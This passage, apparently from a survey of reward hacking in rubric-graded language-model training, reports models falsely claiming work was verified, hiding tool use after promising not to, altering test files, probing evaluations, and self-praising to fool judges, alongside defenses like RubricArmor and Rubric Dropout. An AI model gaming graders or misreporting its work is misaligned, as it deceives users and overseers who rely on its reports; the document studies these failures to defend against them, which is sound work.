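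Anthropic had no direct evidence for or against the second worry, that the model had a general tendency to exploit standards. Its researchers reasoned that such a tendency would probably have shown up in their other safety tests, unless the model recognized those tests as tests. They noted that a better experiment would be to strengthen grader awareness and check whether the model cheated more. They concluded that the results were no cause for concern about the model's alignment, but that developers should monitor grader awareness because too much of it could affect how behavior carries over to real use.

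The conclusion is reasonable for the habits the study measured, but the study covered only coding tasks. It also used a version of the model that differed from the released one in ways that Anthropic says could change the results significantly. Anthropic made no changes to training in direct response to the findings.

### Reports of work that never happened

A model's claim that it followed instructions is mostly harmless when true. But a false report that software has passed its tests can cause serious problems for a user. Anthropic measured how often its models gave misleading accounts of coding work.

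For the code-summary honesty test, researchers took transcripts of coding work that had clearly gone wrong. Tests had failed, requested features were missing, or the model had made design decisions without approval. They asked a model to summarize the work, either as a status report or as a description for colleagues reviewing the code. Some requests were neutral and others invited a cheerful answer, such as "Looks like you did a great job!" The model failed if it didn't volunteer the problems.

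The transcripts came from earlier training runs, and the researchers chose ones in which the original model had misled the user in its final summary. These were real cases of overclaiming, but selecting them this way doesn't show how common overclaiming was during training. The next table gives the failure rates reported by Digital Applied.

| Model | Summaries that failed to disclose the problems |
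|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 6.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% |

The large drop between the 4.6 models and the later ones suggests that training with graders does not have to produce misleading summaries. The differences among the last three models mean little. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so the 1.4-point gap between them must come from the safeguards or from chance. The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, which Anthropic calls a small regression, is only slightly larger.

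The evaluation may also be easier than real work. Its transcripts were shorter than the production sessions in which Anthropic had seen similar failures, and they showed another model's work. A model might disclose another model's failed test more readily than its own. Anthropic still expects the evaluation to predict which models are more honest in production.

Claude searched the transcripts of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 by Anthropic's staff, looking for clear mistakes, and grouped what it found. In 16 of them (1.8%), the model reported work as done or verified when it was not. In another group of 41, it stated an unverified guess as fact. The search could have missed subtler problems, and some of the sessions may have involved nothing that needed verification.

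In one of the 16, a user asked the model to rebuild a workflow that produced a revenue report. The model checked the workflow's structure, the data types and a simulated list of permissions. It was also supposed to run the workflow but didn't, and it still told the user the result was "verified end-to-end". The user ran the workflow immediately, and it failed.

The claim had some support because the model had made several checks, but it presented them as covering one it had skipped. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges often made a similar error, giving full credit for a criterion when an answer met only part of it. A judge could have detected the missing run from the session's full record, which showed every command, but not from the model's final message alone.

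Another model-written description of a code change cited a successful run from the same evening, although the model had changed the code after that run. In a third case, the model warned that a password storage system could confuse two customers' credentials, but it had done nothing in the test session it opened to investigate. These cases show that unsupported claims of verification reach real users, though graders may not have caused them. A model could also skip a check out of overconfidence and describe the result in the standard wording for finished work.

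One transcript links a misleading report more closely to grading. A coding agent found the reference solution to its task in the project's history and used it to choose a name. Nothing in the task forbade this. In its visible reasoning, the model justified the name by saying that it matched the reference and was reasonably short, but its final report didn't mention the reference. Anthropic's tool described the model's activations at that point as "reasoning that must appear as 'good engineering practice' not just 'matching the grader'". The description is suggestive, but it is a single output from a tool that sometimes invents details.

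### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Anthropic weakened a model's representation of being graded. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, instead changed a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards. They were studying reward-seeking, the degree to which a model bases its behavior on such beliefs. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model trying to please its grader and one trying to do what its developers intend act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

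In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave models false beliefs to separate the grader's preferences from those of users. They trained models on thousands of invented memos, news articles, academic papers and other documents that described what different authorities preferred. In one set, the grader favored list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python, while users favored ordinary loops. Another set reversed the preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so the models had no behavior to copy.

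The documents had to put the authorities in conflict. In earlier trials that described only one authority's preference, models inferred that the others shared it. A model that switched to list comprehensions might then have been trying to please its users. With conflicting preferences, the researchers could compare two copies of the same model:

Δ = logit R(grader wants f, other wants the opposite) − logit R(grader wants the opposite, other wants f)

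R is the share of answers that contain the feature f, and its logit is log(R / (1 − R)). A positive Δ means the model follows the grader's preference.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please one of three parties: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified which party a version had been trained to please. The main exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

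They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three features of coding style, six pairs of authorities and both directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader over users, leadership or European law grew during training. When the grader wasn't one of the two authorities, the gap between them changed comparatively little. If the model had only become better at recalling the invented documents, both kinds of gap should have widened.

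Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to complete its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks at any cost and leadership that demanded honesty. The other set reversed the two. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
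|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

At the early checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high when the grader supposedly rewarded completion. At the late checkpoint, they were about 68 times as high. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, also showed a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

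At the late checkpoint, 87% was close to the rate before the model read any of the documents, so the main effect came from the documents that described a grader rewarding honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, probably because both drew attention to honesty and promises.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to alter test files when Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, trained them to pass coding tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favor of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Learning to cheat on tests apparently made both models more responsive to a grader's preferences, even on matters as trivial as loops.

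These results are stronger evidence about motive than a model's written reasoning. In separate tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints mentioned a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at a grader in 39% to 42%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed some cases.

The evidence on how reward-seeking grows comes from one training run, and the checkpoints were not the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before the method worked reliably, so if the method found no reward-seeking in another model, poor documents could be the cause. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't check.

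The paper did not count compliance claims, but in the promise test the late checkpoint wrote "I promise to never use the edit_file tool", used the tool and didn't admit it. Its reasoning weighed leadership's demand for honesty against what the grader would mark as a pass. A model this responsive to its grader could also learn to declare success if it believed the grader rewarded doing so.

The effect was much larger than the changes in presentation that Anthropic found, but the two studies don't conflict. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, and the invented documents stated directly that the grader rewarded dishonest conduct. Anthropic suppressed a representation in a model that was also learning to be honest, and the grader's preferences in that study seem to have been mostly about style.

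### Less cheating, but less disclosure

Reports on newer models are mixed. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organization that tests AI models. Using its standard agent software, METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face.

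In Anthropic's automated tests, the later Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than Mythos 5 to falsely claim that it had completed work. It still attempted to cheat in roughly 20% of the training cases Anthropic examined, but cheating earned it a reward only 0.06% of the time. Better graders and tasks should therefore eventually make such attempts less common. Anthropic also found that about half of its training tasks for operating a computer rewarded some form of cheating or made it possible, and it withdrew those tasks until it could fix them.

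But when Mythos 5.1 did copy an answer, it disclosed the copying even less often than older models had. Closing the loopholes in a task can reduce cheating without making a model's account of its work more honest, because a grader that checks only the result does not penalize an incomplete account.

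## Attempts to harden rubric rewards

Developers can try to stop a model from earning points by merely claiming to meet the criteria by changing the judge's instructions, the rubric or the formula that turns verdicts into a reward, or by training without a judge. Researchers have tried all four approaches, mostly to reduce reward hacking in general. The defense aimed most directly at these claims changes the judge's instructions, but no one has yet used it to produce the reward in a training run.

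### Making the judge quote its evidence

Xinpeng Wang and colleagues devised shortcut-aware grading to measure how much credit empty claims had earned. In the version for GPT-4o-mini, the judge sees the answer with numbered lines and gives two verdicts on each criterion, one as an ordinary grader would and one that ignores shortcuts. The judge supports its verdict by copying one or two passages and giving their line numbers. A script checks that each passage matches the text on the cited line, including punctuation and spacing. The judge also has instructions to treat the answer as untrusted text, so it should not obey a sentence such as "Mark every criterion as met".

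Checking for a matching quotation stops the judge from giving credit for a passage that isn't in the answer, but the quoted words may still be false or fail to meet the criterion. For example, "This answer fully explains the structure of soap molecules" is an exact quotation from the invented answer about soap, and it would also pass the script's other checks because it is neither a heading nor a request for an answer. The judge itself has to reject the claim, which is why the script added so little when Qwen3-32B regraded the self-praising model's answers.

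Requiring quotations may still help before the script runs, because a judge that searches for a supporting passage may find that there isn't one. The experiment can't isolate this effect, because the new instructions also included a rule to ignore claims of compliance.

Some criteria, such as one asking for a well-organized answer, have no single passage to quote. For these, the judge can declare that its verdict rests on the whole response and leave the quotation blank, so the quotation rule gives no protection. Minglai Yang and colleagues argue that such generic criteria are especially easy to exploit, because they recur across prompts and one template can satisfy them wherever they appear.

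Xinpeng Wang and colleagues used this stricter grading only for measurement, so no model has been trained against it. A model trained that way might replace its self-praise with content. It might also learn to write sentences that only look like evidence, such as "The two ends of the molecule have different properties, which explains how soap works." The judge could quote that sentence as evidence even though it doesn't explain how soap works.

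Compute is another obstacle. The training judge could write at most 512 tokens about each answer. Rubrics in RubricHub Science average about 27 criteria, which leaves about 19 tokens for each, enough for a yes or no but rarely for a quotation and an explanation. Each training step has 4,096 answers, so even 300 extra tokens per answer would add more than a million tokens per step.

A judge can also look for text that an answer doesn't need. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) includes a necessity scale from 1 to 7, and an answer gets the top mark only if removing any part would noticeably weaken it. A line of self-praise should lower the score even if it is true. This is close to the test of deleting a suspect sentence and grading what remains, but the judge still has to recognize that the sentence is useless.

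### Criteria against self-praise

Rubrics can penalize self-praise directly. When Yun He and colleagues found their model praising its own answers, they added criteria against self-evaluation. Minglai Yang and colleagues describe the general method as appending a fixed set of negative criteria for known failures, and note that somebody has to write them.

The strength of such a penalty depends on how the verdicts are combined. Under Yun He and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward, a single line of self-praise could cost the model everything. A weighted rubric is more forgiving. Suppose a developer adds a fourth criterion to the soap rubric, worth 5 points, for saying nothing about the answer's own quality. An answer that only mentions hard water then earns 10 of 25 points. If it also claims to explain everything else, it loses 5 points when the judge notices the boast and gains 15 when the judge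 believes it. With probabilities d and p for these two events, the boast pays on average if:

15p > 5d

Even if the judge notices every boast, boasting still raises the score on average when the judge believes the boast more than a third of the time. A judge can mark an answer down for self-praise under one criterion and accept the same sentence as proof under another. The developer therefore has to make the penalty large compared with the credit a claim might earn.

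Noticing self-praise is probably easier than judging whether an explanation is complete, but a rule against self-praise would miss other tricks, such as the outline about solid-state drives, which contained none. Removing self-praise also doesn't supply what is missing from an answer. Yun He and colleagues' model dropped the notes about its jokes but still got their proportions wrong.

A strict rule can also penalize honest text. Some users ask a model to assess its own work, and some criteria require an answer to state how the result was checked. Xinpeng Wang and colleagues anticipated part of this problem by telling their judge not to penalize discussion of evaluation when the user asks for it.

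Developers can add new penalties as they discover new tricks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that maintains a list of negative criteria and has a judge check individual answers against each one. Before the system adds a penalty, a language model compares it with the existing ones, because overlapping penalties would punish the same behavior several times. If the comparison is unclear, the model treats the new penalty as a duplicate. This keeps the list short, but the system could discard a penalty for a new variant of an old trick even if the existing penalty doesn't catch that variant.

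### Repairing rubrics before training

An answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia gets full marks if the rubric's only criterion is naming the capital. *Rubric Armor* (Haocheng Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce RubricArmor, a system that looks for such gaps before training begins. One language model drafts a rubric from the question. Another, the attacker, writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the defect. A grading model scores the answer. A quality judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the score, then decides whether the defect is real and does substantial harm.

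If the flawed answer gets full marks and the quality judge confirms the defect, a repair model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds the valid criteria intact. The cycle runs up to seven times but stops after three rounds without an accepted revision.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers, counting how often a rubric scored the better answer higher. The table compares the full method with partial versions.

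| Source of the rubric | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the question | 70.1% |
| Attacker describes possible defects but writes no answer | 71.7% |
| Attacker writes answers without trying to make them bad | 72.8% |
| Best competing method | 74.0% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Asking a model to criticize its own rubric helped little, and on one set it lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 69.1%. The researchers suggest that when the model fixes defects that don't exist, the revised rubric can penalize good answers. The full method barely lengthened the rubrics, from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one benchmark, so most of the gain must have come from better criteria.

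Haocheng Yang and colleagues also used their RubricArmor rubrics to train three small models on 2,000 real user requests. These models did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with models trained on other rubrics. On AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, the 7-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 39.6%, slightly below the 40.0% it reached when trained on the best competing rubrics. After a correction for answer length, the RubricArmor version was ahead, at 33.6% to 31.9%. The researchers call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since longer answers are a common symptom of it.

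However, these runs may have been too short for much hacking to appear, whichever rubric was used. With 128 requests per update and three passes through the data, training lasted about 47 updates, while models in CHERRL took more than 450 steps to begin exploiting the bonus for self-praise. These numbers aren't strictly comparable because batch sizes differ between the studies.

RubricArmor also looks for weaknesses in the rubric, not in the judge. The attacker has to submit an answer "rather than a plan or instructions to the grader", which excludes some shortcuts that models have learned in real training. The repairs may still help against compliance claims, because each criterion has to state the facts needed to grade it. A judge might accept an announcement as meeting "explains the structure of soap molecules", but is less likely to make that mistake with "states that one end attracts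 water and the other attracts grease". On two of three benchmarks, the relative improvement was largest with the weakest of the alternative grading models, which fits this explanation.

The adversary that Dai and colleagues built comes closer to producing compliance claims. It tries to satisfy as many criteria as possible "while being as useless as possible". Their system compares the result with an honest answer:

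Δ = score of the exploit − score of the honest answer

It then proposes new criteria and keeps only those on which the honest answer scores higher than the exploit, to avoid repairs that would penalize honest answers as much as bad ones. About four fifths of the accepted criteria reward good content, and the rest penalize bad content. If the adversary still wins after the repair, it has found another loophole.

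Both systems do most of their computation before training, whereas a stricter judge adds computation at every step. But both rely on language models to recognize bad answers. Haocheng Yang and colleagues warn that a mistake by their quality judge can end up in the rubric, where it would affect every answer to that question.

### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout leaves the judge and the rubric alone and changes only the reward. At each training step, Minglai Yang and colleagues remove a random fraction f of the criteria, always keeping at least three:

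R = Σ m·w·g / Σ m·w

The weights w and verdicts g are as before, and the new term m is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

All the answers to a prompt must share the same selection of criteria, which changes at the next step. Suppose two answers about soap both explain only the two ends of the molecule. If only one were graded on that criterion, it would earn points and the other would earn none, and training would reinforce a difference due to luck. A shared selection also gives every answer in the group the same denominator, which cancels when the algorithm calculates advantages.

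The method should make it harder to profit from a shortcut that satisfies only one or two criteria. If each criterion has the same independent chance of removal, dropout shrinks every answer's average lead over its group by the same proportion, which has no effect once the algorithm rescales the scores. What changes is the variance of that lead:

variance = f(1 − f) Σ w²δ²

Here δ is the difference between an answer's verdict on a criterion and the group's average verdict. If an answer leads its group by 10 points and half the criteria are dropped at random, its lead averages 5 points. The standard deviation is also 5 if the whole lead comes from one criterion, but 1.6 if it comes from ten criteria worth one point each. An answer that is better in many small ways therefore gives training a steadier signal. Minglai Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established explanation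 of their results.

Dropout, which removes some of the rubric's criteria at each training step, is poorly suited to blanket claims such as "The response meets the rubric criteria." That claim covers whichever criteria remain, so a judge that accepts it will reward it at every step. Dropout is better suited to shortcuts such as a tidy template that satisfies "well-organized" and little else.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score answers to questions from two separate benchmarks. The table gives the reference judge's average scores late in training, from steps 400 to 600.

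| Model size and benchmark | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| 8 billion, HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion, HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7 billion, HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |

The largest model's 7-point gain on ResearchQA is substantial. At step 600, the model met 55.9% of the criteria that called for a comparison, against 41.9% without dropout, so it had kept more of the demanding content. Most of the other gains are small, and nearly all of them come from single runs. The researchers repeated one setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria dropped. The first run scored 26.2 and the second 23.1, about the same as without dropout, so a difference of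 three points can be chance.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. With dropout, the training judge still wrongly credited 29.5% of the criteria late in training, according to the reference judge, compared with 37.3% without it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a much better model than the one dropout produced by step 600. But finding the peak takes a reference judge, which in this study cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so dropout is more useful to developers who can't afford to check often.

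The amount of dropout matters too. Removing 60% of the criteria on the medical task lowered the late score to 27.7, slightly below the score without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything a good answer needs.

Many rubrics repeat the same requirement in different words. If three criteria all reward the same shortcut and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Minglai Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. This raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain comes from comparing the second run of each method on the medical task. In the first pair of runs, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

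*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) keeps all the criteria but splits the reward into several dimensions and balances them, because a rising total can hide changes in its parts. It reports less rubric hacking on chat, science and medical tasks.

### When a countable reward creates a new shortcut

A developer might reward features that a program can measure, such as correct formatting, citations or overlap with a source, instead of relying on a judge that is easily fooled. An output can't raise its score on these measures by claiming to be good, but a model can satisfy them without doing the task.

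In *Better Call Reward*, a legal model trained with a reward for surface features learned to write long, citation-filled answers that never reached a conclusion, and 89.3% of the citations were structurally implausible. On 320 yes-or-no questions, the share of responses that gave an answer fell from 90% to 10.9%, and overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. When the model did answer, it was right more often than before, at 65.7% against 55.6%. It could still answer, but training had made evasion earn more reward.

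Rewards for staying close to a source can encourage copying. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) examines a reward for answers written from retrieved documents, equal to the share of sentences that a checker finds supported. It can be written as:

R = a + ρ(c − a)

Here ρ is the share of sentences that the model copied, c is the share of copied sentences that pass the check, and a is the share of the model's own sentences that pass. If 95% of copied sentences pass and 75% of the model's own do, replacing half of an answer with copied text raises the reward from 0.75 to 0.85, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable. Copied sentences passed more often for every base model and document collection in the study, so copying always raised the reward.

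A strong enough penalty can offset this incentive. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) rewards overlap with relevant evidence and penalizes overlap with irrelevant passages. The reward alone made performance worse because it encouraged copying in general. Results were more sensitive to a weak penalty than to a strong one.

Another remedy is to multiply rewards instead of adding them. *CompassPlay* (2026) trained a model to propose mathematical conjectures and rewarded it for alignment with a reference derived from an existing conjecture. By iteration 75, 96% of its proposals were near copies of the conjecture it had been shown. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty kept the rate below 0.5% from iteration 60 onward. The novelty measure and the copy rate both relied on word overlap, so the model could have learned to disguise its copies. A separate check found that the share of conjectures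 with only the names changed also fell, from 77.5% to 1.0%.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends the same approach for formatting. If c stands for correctness and f for format, with both between 0 and 1, two possible rewards are:

added: R = c + 0.2f

multiplied: R = c(0.8 + 0.2f)

A neat but wrong answer scores 0.2 under the first formula and 0 under the second. The gate works if the developer can check correctness reliably, as in mathematics. In rubric training, the judge usually sets c as well, so a false claim that the judge accepts also gets the answer past the gate.

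### Training without a judge

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) uses no judge to score answers during training, so a false claim can't win a reward. It relies on on-policy distillation alone, whereas Xinpeng Wang and colleagues distilled from a larger teacher and then used reinforcement learning. Here the teacher and student are two copies of the same model. The teacher sees the rubric and never changes, while the student sees only the question and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token the student writes.

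The method relies on the gap between a model's answers with and without the rubric, which Mahmoud and colleagues also measured. In this study, Qwen2.5-7B met 33% of the weighted criteria on medical questions without the rubric and 78% with it. Training transfers part of this improvement to a model that can't see the rubric.

Rezaei and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the GRPO judge and GPT-5.4 as the evaluator. Across four models, self-distillation raised medical scores by an average of 6.1 points and GRPO by 5.9. In science, the average gains were 4.9 and 4.5 points, respectively. These differences are too small to favor either method, especially since most settings had only one run. Individual results also varied. On HealthBench, GRPO improved one 4-billion-parameter model by 3.4 points, while self-distillation didn't improve it.

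GRPO needed 80 judge calls for each training question, or about a million for the medical set and 1.6 million for the scientific one. Self-distillation needed none, and it generated one answer per question in each pass through the data, compared with 16 for GRPO.

It also produced fewer false medical statements. The researchers had a language model extract and check the factual claims in answers to 300 HealthBench questions.

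| Qwen2.5-7B | Factual claims per answer | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.8 | 30.5% |
| After self-distillation | 25.8 | 35.1% |
| After GRPO | 38.4 | 45.1% |

These claims are about medicine rather than about whether the answer meets the criteria, and a language model did the checking. Still, the figures imply roughly 17 false statements per answer after GRPO, 9 after self-distillation and 5 before any training, so removing the judge reduced the harm but did not prevent it.

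Self-distillation could still teach compliance claims if the teacher favored them. The teacher is instructed to satisfy the rubric without referring to it directly, but Rezaei and colleagues worried that reasoning models would mention the criteria in their private reasoning and pass the habit on. They excluded the reasoning from training, which improved scores by 2 to 4 points. The method does remove the feedback that made claims spread in other runs, because a claim the teacher rates as unlikely is not rewarded for sounding convincing. Rezaei and colleagues did not count compliance claims, so this advantage is untested.

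The fixed teacher also limits how much the student can learn. On questions like those in training, the students recovered about 20% of the teacher's advantage in medicine and 11% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, GRPO roughly matched self-distillation in medicine and beat it in science, 39.2 to 35.9. A developer who can afford a reliable judge may therefore get better results by keeping the judge.

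### Comparison with the defenses of essay scoring

Several of these methods have close counterparts in essay scoring. The important difference is that a policy can adjust to a defense over hundreds of training updates.

| Defense | Closest counterpart in essay scoring | What it addresses | Has a model trained against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-aware grading | Pearson's template detector | Known tricks and missing support | No |
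| Criteria against self-praise | Flags for copied or repeated text | A known trick | Yes, but with examples instead of rates |
| RubricArmor | Higgins and Heilman's simulated cheating | Missing or vague requirements | Yes, for about 47 updates |
| Rubric Dropout | None | Dependence on a few criteria | Yes, for up to two passes through the data |
| Self-distillation | None | Errors by the training judge | No judge to train against |

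Shortcut-aware grading and Pearson's detector both combine a list of known tricks with a check for genuine content. RubricArmor ties credit more closely to substance by rewriting the requirement itself. Rubric Dropout doesn't detect tricks or check content, so its benefit doesn't depend on the trick being known already.

A human rater at ETS could correct a false alarm, but in rubric training a mistaken penalty usually goes straight into the model's next update. If the judge often misclassifies useful summaries as self-praise, the model may learn to stop writing them.

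Developers could reserve human attention for cases that fail a test like the one Higgins and Heilman proposed. Akter, Shihab and Sharma, in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, make controlled changes to separate improvements in content from gains that exploit the evaluator, for example through formatting. They tested the method on 2,156 expert-labeled episodes from 15 reinforcement learning environments. It caught 81.7% of the gaming, and 78.4% of its warnings were correct. That is accurate enough to help choose cases for review, but a reward that relied on it alone would still reinforce almost one in five of the gamed episodes.
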